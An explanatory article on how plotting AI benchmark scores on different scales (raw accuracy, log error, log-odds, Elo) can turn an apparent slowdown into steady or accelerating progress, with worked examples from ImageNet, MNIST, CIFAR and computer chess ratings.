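# How the choice of scale has reversed conclusions about AI progress slowing or accelerating

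## Why a curve can slow on one scale and speed up on another

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems, usually by the share of tasks that a system solves. People often plot the best scores over time and take a flattening curve as a sign that progress is slowing, or a steepening one as a sign that it is speeding up, but the curve's shape depends on the scale of the vertical axis. A system that improves from 98% to 99% correct has gained only one percentage point, yet it has halved its error rate. If the error rate keeps halving at a steady pace, the curve levels off when the axis shows the percentage correct, but forms a straight line when the axis shows the error rate on a logarithmic scale.

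Progress is slowing when equal periods bring smaller gains on the chosen scale, even if the curve is still rising. It is steady when the gains stay equal and accelerating when they grow. A reversal occurs when plotting the same data on another scale changes which of these three descriptions applies.

### The scales in use

Raw accuracy, p, is the share of benchmark items that a system answers correctly, and the error rate is 1 − p. Log error, −ln(1 − p), rises by the same amount (about 0.69) each time the error rate halves, whether from 40% to 20% or from 2% to 1%. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether cheap models will catch up with expensive ones, connects this scale with engineers' habit of counting "nines of reliability", since 90%, 99% and 99.9% are equally spaced on it. Log error has no upper limit, whereas raw accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

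Odds are the share of right answers, p, divided by the share of wrong ones, so a score of 75% gives odds of 3. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio, ln(p/(1 − p)). They are zero at 50% and symmetrical around it, with 90% at +2.20 and 10% at −2.20. Log-odds stretch both ends of the percentage range, while log error stretches only the top. Log-odds are infinite at exactly 0% or 100%, so Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, move such scores slightly toward 50% before converting them.

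In chess and other contests, analysts use ratings instead of percentages. On the Elo scale, a fixed difference between two players' ratings always means the same expected share of points. Elo is closely related to log-odds. Fogelson and colleagues point out that a player's Elo rating is the logarithm of a "strength", defined so that a player of strength A beats one of strength B with probability A/(A + B). The odds of winning are therefore A/B.

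Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, estimates each system's ability and each item's difficulty together, based on which systems solved which items. In the simplest version, which *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses for AI benchmarks, the log-odds of a correct answer equal ability minus difficulty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Its formula is score = σ(α(C − D)), where C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is a slope for the benchmark, and σ is the S-shaped function that converts log-odds to a percentage. With only one benchmark in the data, C is just the log-odds of the score, shifted and rescaled by constants.

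Saying that gains are getting smaller or larger assumes an interval scale, on which equal differences stand for equal amounts of the thing measured. Celsius is an interval scale. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness is only ordinal, meaning that it ranks minerals but the step from 3 to 4 need not equal the step from 8 to 9. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* distinguishes the two kinds by which conversions preserve their information. An interval scale can only be shifted and stretched, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, while an ordinal scale allows any conversion that preserves order. Benchmark scores can rank systems, at least roughly, but whether any of them form an interval scale is disputed. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (Lizka, 2026) argues that most do not.

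Psychologists and economists faced this problem long before AI researchers did. In *On interpretation of interactions*, Loftus (1978) argued that a result stated in response probabilities means little until the researcher specifies how those probabilities map onto the underlying trait. In *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3*, Bond and Lang (2012) reported that the reading gap between black and white children grew from 0.25 standard deviations in kindergarten to 0.61 by third grade on the published scale of one American survey. Other plausible scales that ranked the children in the same order reversed this growth, and in a second survey they greatly reduced the gap's growth during the early school years.

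### Two short series

Suppose the best score on one benchmark is 50%, then 75% a year later, then 87.5% a year after that. On another benchmark, the best scores are 10%, 20% and 35%. The gains are as follows.

| Scale | 50%, 75%, 87.5% | 10%, 20%, 35% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw accuracy | 25, then 12.5 points: slowing | 10, then 15 points: accelerating |
| Log error | 0.69, then 0.69: steady | 0.12, then 0.21: accelerating |
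| Log-odds | 1.10, then 0.85: slowing mildly | 0.81, then 0.77: slowing very slightly |
| Odds | 2, then 4: accelerating | 0.14, then 0.29: accelerating |

The first series slows, holds steady or accelerates depending on the scale. The second accelerates on every scale except log-odds, where its gains are nearly equal and, if anything, shrink.

If errors in the first series keep halving, the slowdown in log-odds fades. The next two gains are 0.76 and 0.73, and later gains approach 0.69. This happens because log-odds equal log error plus ln p, and ln p approaches zero as p approaches 100%. The two scales therefore give almost the same curve near the top of a benchmark, but they differ more at lower scores, and at 10% or 20% the choice between them matters a good deal.

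Raw accuracy has to slow eventually because it cannot exceed 100%. A system that scores 87.5% and gains 12.5 points a year can keep that pace for only one more year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, describes the usual relation between ability and score as an S-curve, in which the score stays near a floor while the system is far too weak for the benchmark, then rises with ability, and levels off once almost every answer is right. If ability rises steadily, raw accuracy therefore accelerates first and then slows, and someone who saw only the percentages might report a breakthrough followed by a stall.

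The relationship between computing power and error rates is another reason to take log error seriously. Fogelson and colleagues show that, under standard scaling laws and some idealising assumptions, each halving of a small error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute. If compute grows exponentially, log error would then fall in a straight line over time, while gains in raw accuracy would slow.

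### The condition for a reversal

Write x for the score on the first scale and y = g(x) for the same score on the second, where g is a smooth function that rises with x. Let x′ be the pace of progress on the first scale and x″ the rate at which that pace changes, so that a negative x″ means slowing. Differentiating twice with respect to time gives

y″ = g″(x)(x′)² + g′(x)x″.

The last term, g′x″, reflects the curvature of the data. It has the same sign as x″ because g is increasing, which makes g′ positive. The term with g″ comes from the curvature of the rescaling and would be present even if the data followed a straight line. The change of scale reverses the conclusion only if the two terms have opposite signs and the g″ term is larger in magnitude. For a curve that slows on the first scale, this means that g″/g′ must exceed −x″/(x′)².

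When x is raw accuracy as a fraction between 0 and 1, g″/g′ is 1/(1 − x) for log error, (2x − 1)/(x(1 − x)) for log-odds and 2/(1 − x) for odds. At 75% accuracy, the values are 4, 2.67 and 8. For a smooth curve along which errors halve every year, −x″/(x′)² at the same point is also 4. Log error therefore cancels the slowdown exactly, log-odds cancel two thirds of it, and odds more than cancel it, so the curve accelerates. These results match the left-hand column of the table.

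Converting raw scores to log error adds upward bend to a curve at every score. Converting them to log-odds adds upward bend above 50%, downward bend below it, and none at 50%. A curve that accelerates in raw points therefore also accelerates in log error, and if it stays above 50%, it accelerates in log-odds too. A curve that slows in raw points while below 50% also slows in log-odds. Slowdowns above 50% and accelerations below it need checking, because steady progress along the S-curve produces both.

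The formula squares the rate of progress, so changing the scale can more easily reverse the trend of a fast-moving curve than a slow one. If scores go from 80% to 80.1% to 80.19%, the gain shrinks by only a tenth, whereas a fall from 25 points to 12.5 halves it. But progress in the first case is so slow that −x″/(x′)² is about 100, compared with a g″/g′ of 5 for log error, and the curve slows on every scale in the table.

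If a new scale only shifts and stretches the old one, g″ is zero and no reversal can occur. Scales from item response theory and related methods have no natural zero or unit, so Ho and colleagues fixed theirs by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. A different anchor would change all the numbers but not the conclusion about whether progress is slowing. Assuming a different form for the S-curve that scores follow could change that conclusion, because it can bend the capability curve.

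Log-odds of a total score can also mislead when the items are unevenly hard. Imagine a benchmark with half its items at difficulty −3 and half at +3, and systems whose ability climbs in equal steps through −3, −1, 1 and 3. Item response theory predicts accuracies of about 25%, 45%, 55% and 75%. The gains are 20, 10 and 20 points, or 0.89, 0.41 and 0.89 in log-odds. Progress appears to slow and then recover on both scales, even though ability rose steadily, because the middle systems could already do most of the easy items but few of the hard ones. Uneven difficulty is common. Sun and colleagues estimated item difficulties for 25 popular benchmarks, and in 10 of them the difficulties differed from an even spread by an average of at least a tenth of the full difficulty range.

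Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, hid half of each model's scores and predicted them from the rest, testing seven ways of transforming the scores first. Log-odds and the similar probit transform were among the best, with a typical error of about 4.6 points. But a transform that kept only each model's rank on each benchmark did almost as well with the same prediction method (4.66 points against 4.63). The result therefore supports log-odds as a convenient scale for comparing benchmarks, but gives little reason to think that equal steps in log-odds are equal steps in ability.

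### Ceilings and guessing

The formulas so far assume that scores can run from 0% to 100%, but the actual range is often narrower. The ceiling, the highest score attainable in practice, can be below 100% because some items have wrong answer keys. The chance level is the score that guessing would earn, such as 25% on four-option questions. Ho and colleagues acknowledge both limits but leave them out of their basic formula. Some versions of item response theory include a guessing parameter.

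With a ceiling c and a chance level a, log error for a score p becomes −ln((c − p)/(c − a)) and log-odds become ln((p − a)/(c − p)). The chance level only adds a constant to log error, so it doesn't affect the curve's shape on that scale. It does affect the shape in log-odds, where the added bend now changes direction halfway between a and c instead of at 50%. For four-option questions with a perfect answer key (a = 25%, c = 100%), the halfway point is 62.5%.

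These corrections can reverse a conclusion on their own. If a tenth of the answer keys are wrong, the ceiling is 90%, and the earlier scores of 50%, 75% and 87.5% leave avoidable errors of 40, 15 and 2.5 points. The gains in log error change from 0.69 and 0.69 to 0.98 and 1.79, and those in log-odds from 1.10 and 0.85 to 1.39 and 1.95. Progress that was steady in log error and slowing in log-odds now accelerates on both scales. If the ceiling is five points higher, at 95%, progress still accelerates in log error but again slows slightly in log-odds (1.22, then 1.13).

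Correcting for guessing can also reverse the trend when scores are low. Scores of 30%, 40% and 55% accelerate in ordinary log-odds, with gains of 0.44 and 0.61. If the questions have four options, the corrected gains are 1.25 and 0.98, which is a slowdown. The first system scored barely above chance, so the correction lowers its log-odds the most and enlarges the first gain. Its corrected score is also the most sensitive to luck.

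### How common saturation is

A benchmark is saturated when its best scores are too near the maximum to separate strong systems. A logarithmic scale does not fix this. On a test of 200 questions, going from 98% to 99% takes two more right answers, but in log error it counts as much as going from 50% to 75%, which takes fifty, because both steps halve the error rate. Sampling error is about one point for a system at 98%, so an apparent halving of its errors may be noise.

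Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured how often language-model benchmarks saturate. For each of 60 benchmarks, they compared the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the statistical uncertainty of that gap. They converted the ratio into an index between 0 and 1, which is high when the top systems are indistinguishable. Twenty-nine benchmarks scored at least 0.7, which they class as high or very high saturation, and 14 of those scored 0.9 or more. The saturated share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old, but the difference was not statistically significant.

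"About half" is a rough figure. The study defines saturation as the top systems being tied near the ceiling, and stagnation as a tie well below it, where a new kind of model might still pull ahead. But its index uses the best observed score as the ceiling, so a benchmark with five systems tied at 40% can also get a high saturation value. The categories also depend on the index's settings. When Akhtar and colleagues compared the top three systems instead of the top five, only 48.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five. Under two other ways of accounting for test size, only 23.3% and 18.3% did. The ranking of benchmarks by saturation changed much less, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.92.

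## ImageNet errors from 2010 to the early 2020s

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs that online workers sorted into over 20,000 categories. From 2010 to 2017 its organisers held an annual contest, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million images. Every team trained on the same data, and the organisers scored every program on the same held-out test images. According to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), this made competing designs directly comparable on a larger scale than ever before.

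The contest's headline score was the top-5 error, the share of pictures for which none of a program's five guesses matches the label. The stricter top-1 error considers only the first guess. Programs get five guesses because each picture has one official label but may show several things. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a picture labelled "desk" that also contains a screen and a coffee mug. The paper also points out that five guesses can be too lenient, because ImageNet has five categories of turtle and a program that recognises a turtle can be sure of a match by naming all five.

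### A slowdown claimed and withdrawn

A January 2017 blog survey of AI progress reported that image recognition was levelling off. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, had sharply improved accuracy on ImageNet in 2012, but gains slowed afterwards as programs approached or passed human accuracy. The survey suggested that image recognition might be nearly solved, or that deep learning might be close to its limits there.

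Someone then pointed out to the author that accuracy has to flatten near 100%. The author withdrew the claim and plotted log error instead. On that scale, 2010 to 2016 looked roughly like a straight line with a jump in 2012, similar to the rise of chess programs' Elo ratings. The author also changed the forecast, now expecting more computing power and data to keep bringing steady improvements, at least for a while.

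The table below checks the correction year by year. Most of the errors come from Eckersley and Nasser's *Measuring the Progress of AI Research*, a collection of results from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. For 2014 it lists a program called VGG, with an error of 7.4%, but GoogLeNet won with 6.7%, according to the contest's official account, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). The gains are calculated from unrounded errors where available.

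| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Gain in points | Gain in log error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | NEC-UIUC | 28.2% | | |
| 2011 | XRCE | 25.8% | 2.4 | 0.09 |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 9.3 | 0.45 |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 4.7 | 0.34 |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 5.0 | 0.56 |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.6% | 3.1 | 0.63 |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 3.0% | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.3% | 0.7 | 0.28 |

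Measured in percentage points, AlexNet's gain in 2012 was by far the largest, and by 2015 the yearly gain had fallen to a third of that. In log error, GoogLeNet and ResNet both gained more than AlexNet. Switching to log error therefore turns the slowdown from 2012 to 2015 into an acceleration, with a dip in 2013. Log-odds show the same pattern, with gains of 0.57, 0.39, 0.62 and 0.66 in those four years.

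From 2015 to 2017, however, progress slowed on both scales. The winning error had halved about every 16 months from 2012 to 2015, but at the new pace halving it would have taken three years.

Whether progress was "steady" in log error therefore depends on which years are included. A parabola fitted to the log errors shows how much the yearly gain changes from one year to the next. For 2010 to 2015, the gain grows by 0.11 a year, a clear acceleration given an average gain of about 0.4. Adding 2016 cuts this growth to 0.04, and adding 2017 as well cuts it to 0.01, which is practically a straight line. But the line is this straight because progress was slow at the start and end of the period and fast in the middle. From AlexNet in 2012 to 2017, the yearly gain shrinks by 0.06 a year. Progress in raw accuracy slows in all four of these periods. None of the fits is precise, since each uses only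 six to eight data points. Still, the blog survey had results only up to 2016, and "roughly linear" was a fair description of those years.

The gains for 2011 and 2012 are less certain than the later ones, because the organisers changed the exact categories during the first years and kept the data fixed only from 2012. They still consider the results comparable, since the size of the task stayed the same. Using VGG's 7.4% instead of GoogLeNet's 6.7% would shift some of the 2014 gain to 2015, giving 0.46 for 2014 and 0.73 for 2015, and make the 2015 peak sharper.

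Faulty labels might also explain part of the slow finish, but the gain in log error still halves after allowing for them. If no sensible answer would match the label for 1% of the test pictures, subtracting that 1% from every error raises the average gain for 2016 and 2017 from 0.23 to 0.36, and the average for 2014 and 2015 from 0.60 to 0.72. The unavoidable share can hardly be much above 1%, because later systems went almost that low. AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021), an edition of Stanford University's yearly AI survey, gives the best top-5 accuracy as 98.8%, for a system that had extra training images. Its 1.2% error is 0.63 better in log error than the 2017 winner's. That improvement took about three and a half years and equals ResNet's gain in 2015 alone.

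### Whether AlexNet was a break in the trend

AlexNet was the only deep learning program in the 2012 contest. It beat the runner-up by about 10 percentage points, according to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019). Every other team that year got at least a quarter of the pictures wrong, as all teams had in 2010 and 2011. By 2014 nearly all entries used deep learning.

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates how many years of progress at the earlier pace AlexNet delivered at once. AI Impacts, a research group, has looked for such jumps in the history of many technologies, and here it tested whether the jump exceeded ten years. The jump was equal to 3 years of progress when measured by the error rate, 4 by its logarithm and 6 by its inverse (one divided by the error rate).

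The winners' errors are enough to reproduce these numbers. The error fell by 2.4 points between 2010 and 2011, and AlexNet cut it by another 9.3 points the next year. At the earlier pace, that cut would have taken 3.9 years. Subtracting the one year that had passed leaves a jump of about 3 years. The same calculation gives a jump of 4.0 years in log error and 5.6 years in inverse error. The jump is also 5.6 years on the odds scale, because the inverse error equals the odds of a right answer plus one.

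The conclusion that there was no jump of more than ten years holds on all three scales, although the jump is twice as large on the last scale as on the first. But the conclusion rests on very little evidence, because the "earlier pace" comes from a single pair of years and AI Impacts calls the shape of the curve before AlexNet "entirely ambiguous". If the 2011 winner's error had been one percentage point higher, at 26.8%, the same calculation would give jumps of about 6, 8 and 11.5 years, and AlexNet would count as a jump of more than ten years only on the inverse scale.

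AI Impacts argues for using the logarithm or the inverse of the error rate rather than the plain error rate, because cutting the rate from 50% to 49% should be easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. This reasoning doesn't establish whether the logarithm or the inverse is better.

### MNIST and other small benchmarks

The blog author then plotted log error for six image-recognition benchmarks, using a crowdsourced list of published results. All except possibly MNIST trended upward, and some looked clearly linear.

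MNIST is a test of reading handwritten digits. In 1998 the best programs misread 0.7% to 0.8% of them. Eckersley and Nasser list a best error of 0.40% in 2003, 0.39% in 2006, 0.35% in 2010, 0.23% in 2012 and 0.21% in 2013, with no further improvement by the end of their list in early 2016. Progress slowed after 2003 on both the plain and log scales. The error fell by 0.06 to 0.08 percentage points a year from 1998 to 2003, and by 0.02 points a year over the next ten years. The log of the error fell by 0.11 to 0.14 a year in the first period and by 0.06 a year in the second.

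The slowdown was uneven. Log error hardly moved between 2003 and 2006, and most of the later gain came between 2010 and 2012. The final results are also weak evidence of which program is better. MNIST's test set has 10,000 digits, so the drop from 0.23% to 0.21% is a difference of two digits, which chance could easily explain.

Four other image benchmarks in the same collection provide a further check. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain tiny photographs in 10 and 100 categories, STL-10 contains somewhat larger photographs, and SVHN contains house numbers from street photographs. The table splits each benchmark's record into an earlier and a later period and gives the average yearly gain in each.

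| Benchmark | Period | Best error | Points per year | Log error per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | July 2011 to December 2012 | 20.0% to 9.5% | 7.4 | 0.52 |
| | December 2012 to February 2015 | 9.5% to 3.5% | 2.7 | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-100 | June 2012 to September 2014 | 45.8% to 24.3% | 9.5 | 0.28 |
| | September 2014 to May 2016 | 24.3% to 22.7% | 1.0 | 0.04 |
| STL-10 | December 2011 to July 2013 | 39.9% to 29.9% | 6.5 | 0.19 |
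| | July 2013 to November 2016 | 29.9% to 22.2% | 2.3 | 0.09 |
| SVHN | July 2012 to June 2013 | 4.9% to 1.9% | 3.1 | 0.97 |
| | June 2013 to October 2015 | 1.9% to 1.7% | 0.1 | 0.06 |

Only CIFAR-10 comes close to a reversal. Its gains fall by almost two thirds when measured in points, but by about an eighth when measured in log error. This near-reversal depends on ending the comparison in February 2015, because the list has no better CIFAR-10 result up to the middle of 2017. The other three also slow on both scales. The periods are a matter of choice and the list may have gaps, but these records are better evidence that results were still improving than that they were improving at a steady pace.

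### The plateau in top-1 accuracy

After the contest ended, researchers kept testing programs on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, and top-1 accuracy became the usual score. The AI Index's 2021 report, among the first to note a plateau, put the best result at 90.2%, from a Google team in January 2021, and described performance on some of the largest benchmarks as "starting to flatten". AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) gives 91.0% for 2022, a "very marginal" improvement of 0.1 points in a year. In Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023), an interview about that report, Vanessa Parli of the AI Index steering committee cited the ImageNet figure and said of such benchmarks that "there just isn't really any improvement to be made". Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance*, a summary of a later edition, lists ImageNet among the benchmarks that AI had saturated.

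This slowdown appears on both scales, though it is slightly less severe in log error. The 2023 report says that accuracy had risen by 27.7 points in a decade, which implies a starting accuracy of 63.3% and an average gain of 2.8 points a year. In 2022 accuracy rose from 90.9% to 91.0%, only 4% of the average gain. Log error fell by an average of 0.14 a year over the decade and by 0.011 in 2022, or 8% of the average.

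If the accuracy ceiling were below 100%, the 2022 gain would be larger in log error. But for it to match the decade's average, the ceiling would have to be about 91.15%, just above the best score. We can't rule this out from the scores alone, so the answer depends on how good the labels are.

### How wrong labels limit the score

For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had seven trained annotators relabel all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The annotators could consult suggestions from AI models. About 12% of the original labels were judged incorrect, including those on the 3.8% of images that show nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. A third of the images contain objects from more than one category, so a program can correctly name an object in the image and still be marked wrong.

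An earlier check suggests that label problems also affect pictures that don't look suspicious. For *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), experts reviewed ImageNet pictures that an algorithm had flagged as probably mislabelled and others that it had not. They found problems with 41.4% of the flagged labels and 16.0% of the unflagged ones. More than half of the problems in the unflagged group were pictures with a second valid label.

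The best programs match more than 91% of ImageNet's labels, above the 88% ceiling one might expect if 12% of the labels are wrong. This is possible because a program can learn the labellers' habits along with the objects. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with pictures officially labelled "desktop computer". Most of them also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, each of which is a category of its own. A program that picked one of the valid labels at random would match the official one for 29.9% of these pictures. Noisy Student, one of the best programs at the time, matched it for 71.1%, so it had evidently learned which of several correct labels ImageNet tends to use.

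Programs also reproduce plain labeling mistakes. Volkov and colleagues report that EVA-02, the strongest program they tested, agreed with 91.3% of the original labels on images that show at least one valid category, or about 43,940 of 48,114. Where the original label was acceptable, EVA-02 answered correctly about 42,570 times, so it matched at most that many acceptable labels. At least 1,370 or so of its matches must therefore have been with wrong labels, which is about a third of the 4,150 wrong labels. Some of these mistakes are presumably systematic, such as one snake species regularly labeled as another, and the training images may well share them.

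ImageNet has no fixed accuracy ceiling to use in the formula for log error, because models can learn labeling mistakes that follow a pattern but not random ones, and nobody knows the proportion of each. Several groups have instead corrected the labels or collected new pictures to see whether late progress then looks larger or smaller, with conflicting results.

### New pictures: larger gains in points, smaller in log error

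Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, suspected that years of tuning programs on the same images had inflated the scores, which would make part of the late progress an illusion. They collected 10,000 new images from the same website, Flickr, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Top-1 accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on these images. The best program's top-5 accuracy dropped from 96% to 90%, which they equate to losing about five years of progress.

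But the later programs lost slightly less accuracy on the new pictures than the earlier ones did. Accuracy on the new pictures was about 1.11 times accuracy on the old ones, minus 20.2 points, so each point gained on the old pictures went with a gain of about 1.11 points on the new ones. Recht and colleagues conclude that there were no diminishing returns, which is strong evidence against the suspicion that the later gains were inflated.

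The straight line matters more than its slope for judging whether progress is slowing or accelerating, because it multiplies early and late gains in points by the same 1.11. A series that slows in points on the old pictures therefore also slows on the new ones. Gains are larger on the new pictures when measured in points, but smaller when measured in log error. Between AlexNet and PNASNet, the best program in the comparison, accuracy rose from 56.5% to 82.9% on the old pictures and from 44.0% to 72.2% on the new ones. That is a gain of 26.4 points on the old pictures and 28.2 on the new, but in log error it is 0.93 on the old and 0.70 on the new.

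Scores also depended on a seemingly minor choice about which pictures to include in the test. The workers who checked the candidate pictures did not always agree that a picture showed the intended object. When Recht and colleagues used only the pictures that most workers had accepted, accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original test instead of 12 points lower. This 14-point difference is as large as the whole range of scores among programs after AlexNet, even though all the pictures had correct labels. Because log error is sensitive to how close a score is to 100%, the same programs could show quite different gains depending on how clear the pictures are.

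A third scale, the probit, avoids some of this. It stretches both ends of the percentage range much as log-odds do, and Recht and colleagues found that old and new accuracies fit a straight line even better on it. They offer a simple model that would explain the fit, in which each program has a skill, each picture has a difficulty, and the difficulties follow a bell curve. Changing the average or spread of the difficulties then only shifts and stretches the probit scores. If the model is right, using a harder set of pictures would not change whether progress appears to be slowing or accelerating on the probit scale, but it could on the log-error scale. They present the model as a plausible illustration, not as the true explanation.

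### New labels: two directions

Beyer and colleagues kept the original pictures and collected new labels. AI models proposed candidate labels, and five people judged each one. A program's ReaL accuracy is how often its first guess was among the accepted labels. Each extra point of accuracy on the original labels was associated with 0.86 points of ReaL accuracy among the weaker half of the programs tested, but only 0.51 among the stronger half. Late progress therefore looks smaller on the new labels, and Beyer and colleagues attribute part of the gains on the old ones to programs learning the habits of the original labelling.

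ResNet-152 appeared about three years after AlexNet, and Noisy Student about four years after that. On the original labels, the yearly gain dropped from 6.9 points in the first period to 2.6 in the second. On the ReaL labels, it dropped from 6.9 to 1.5. In log error, the slowdown is mild on the original labels, from 0.22 to 0.16 a year, and severe on the ReaL labels, from 0.28 to 0.12. Correcting the labels matters more here than changing the scale.

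The 2026 relabelling supports the same conclusion. From EffNet-L2 to EVA-02, the two strongest models that Volkov and colleagues tested, accuracy rises by 1.5 points and log error falls by 0.16 on the original labels. On the corrected labels, accuracy rises by 0.9 points and log error falls by 0.10.

Shankar and colleagues reached a different result with more expert labour. Three of them spent months judging every distinct answer that 72 programs from 2012 to 2018 had given on about 40,000 images, half of which came from the new test set of Recht and colleagues. They wrote a 400-page guide to the categories and consulted a dog-show judge on the hardest breeds. When any answer the experts accepted counted as correct, the programs scored a median of 8.9 points above their top-1 accuracy, and the two scores were almost perfectly linearly related. Measured in points, the curve of progress therefore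 has nearly the same shape with the experts' labels as with the original ones.

They change a great deal in log error, because scores in the nineties are much closer to 100%. Two programs, ResNet-50 from 2015 and FixRes from 2019, have scores on all the label sets. The figures in the last two rows come from samples of 1,000 images each.

| Test | ResNet-50 | FixRes | Gain in points | Gain in log error |
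| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old pictures, original labels | 76.1% | 86.4% | 10.3 | 0.56 |
| Old pictures, ReaL labels | 82.9% | 89.7% | 6.8 | 0.51 |
| Old pictures, expert labels | 84.2% | 95.5% | 11.3 | 1.26 |
| New pictures, expert labels | 75.7% | 89.6% | 13.9 | 0.85 |

FixRes's score of 95.5% has an error range of 94.0% to 96.7%, but even 94.0% would mean a gain of 0.97 on the old pictures. The ReaL and expert labels disagree mostly about the better program, probably because the ReaL labels are incomplete. Only six models supplied the candidate labels, and non-experts judged them, so an unusual but correct answer could easily be missing. Better programs probably give more such answers. The expert labels cover fewer images but were made more carefully, so they deserve more weight here.

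They also undermine the idea that programs levelled off because they had already passed human accuracy. The usual human benchmark, a top-5 error of 5.1%, comes from one graduate student who practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500, as the 2021 AI Index report notes. Shankar and colleagues trained five people far more thoroughly. All five did better than the programs of early 2015, when the first claims of superhuman accuracy appeared, and the best scored 97.3% on the old pictures, still slightly ahead of FixRes.

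### The last few percent

*When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) extended the expert labels to the models of the plateau years. It focused mainly on ViT-3B, a large Google model with a top-1 accuracy of 89.5%. The model scored 96.3% on the earlier expert labels, with 676 apparent mistakes. A panel of five reviewed each mistake and found that in 298 cases (44%), the model's answer was right, the correct answer was unclear or the label was at fault. The corrected accuracy was 97.9%.

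This makes late progress look even larger in log error. From ResNet-50 to ViT-3B, accuracy rises by similar amounts, 13.5 points on top-1 and 13.0 on the revised expert labels, but log error falls by 0.83 on the first measure and 1.93 on the second. Some of that difference is an artefact, because the panel reviewed ViT-3B's mistakes and not ResNet-50's, so only ViT-3B's score includes correct answers that earlier reviewers had missed. With ViT-3B's score from before the review, log error on the expert labels still falls by 1.41.

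The effect of such a review is clearest in the next step, from ViT-3B to Greedy Soups, a slightly better model with a top-1 accuracy of 90.9%. Greedy Soups at first made 341 mistakes on the revised labels, against 378 for ViT-3B, a gain of 0.10 in log error. After the panel had reviewed its new answers too, only 249 mistakes remained, and the gain was 0.42. So about three quarters of the apparent progress between the two models depended on people checking answers that no earlier model had given. Without that work, a benchmark with incomplete labels will tend to show a plateau even if models are still improving.

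But the panel considered about 40% of ViT-3B's remaining errors major, meaning that a person who knew the categories would find them obviously wrong. From these, Vasudevan and colleagues made a test of 68 pictures on which at least three of four selected models had failed badly. Most older models, from AlexNet to the ResNets, got between 10 and 25 of them right. Greedy Soups got 19, and a version of the model CoCa that had further training on ImageNet got 42, although their top-1 accuracies are nearly the same, at 90.9% and 91.0%. The comparison is unfair to Greedy Soups because it was one of the four models whose failures were used to choose the pictures.

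## Computer chess ratings: linear or exponential progress

An Elo rating, unlike a percentage score, has no built-in maximum. The ratings of the best chess programs rose in a nearly straight line for more than thirty years. People argued about whether that line meant linear or exponential progress and how soon it would end, whereas with ImageNet they had to explain away a flattening curve.

### How a rating difference becomes a score

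A chess player earns one point for a win, half a point for a draw and nothing for a loss. The expected score is the average number of points per game. For a player rated D points above the opponent, the Elo formula predicts an expected score of

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)).

Under the Elo formula, a player with a 100-point rating lead is expected to score 64% of the available points, rising to 76% with a 200-point lead and 91% with a 400-point lead. Dividing the stronger player's expected score by the weaker player's gives the odds, 10^(D/400), where D is the rating difference. The odds double about every 120 rating points. After each game, a player's rating changes by K(S − E), where S is the actual score, E is the expected score and K sets the size of the adjustment. Players therefore gain rating points only by doing better than the formula predicts.

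The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to everyone's rating would not change any prediction. Ratings can also miss progress that all players share. Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026), in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, found a likely example in 3.9 million games between human players. After a much stronger version of the free chess program Stockfish came out in September 2020, the share of draws rose from about 24% to 28%. Stronger players draw more often, so the rise suggests that play improved, yet the distribution of ratings hardly moved. By their estimate, players rated 2000 after the pandemic drew about as often as players rated 2144 had before it. Better preparation with chess programs would explain this, although the data don't show how players prepared. Rating lists for programs are less prone to this problem because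 an old version never improves and can keep playing new ones.

### Felten's straight line and ExpElo

In January 2018 Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton University, used chess to argue against an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines at a runaway pace. Writing for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), Felten plotted the ratings of the best programs since the 1980s. They had risen in a remarkably straight line, by about 50 points a year, even though computing power had grown by about 60% a year and algorithms had also improved exponentially. Exponential growth in these inputs had therefore produced only linear growth in ratings. If designing machines is like chess in this respect, so that intelligence improves at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, then intelligence at time T grows like T log T, barely faster than a straight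 line.

Computer chess ratings rose linearly only on average. On a rating list that Swedish testers kept from 1984 to 2023, the top rating rose about 54 points a year up to 2017. But it rose 303 points in 2008, when a new program and faster hardware arrived together, and only 3 points over the next five years.

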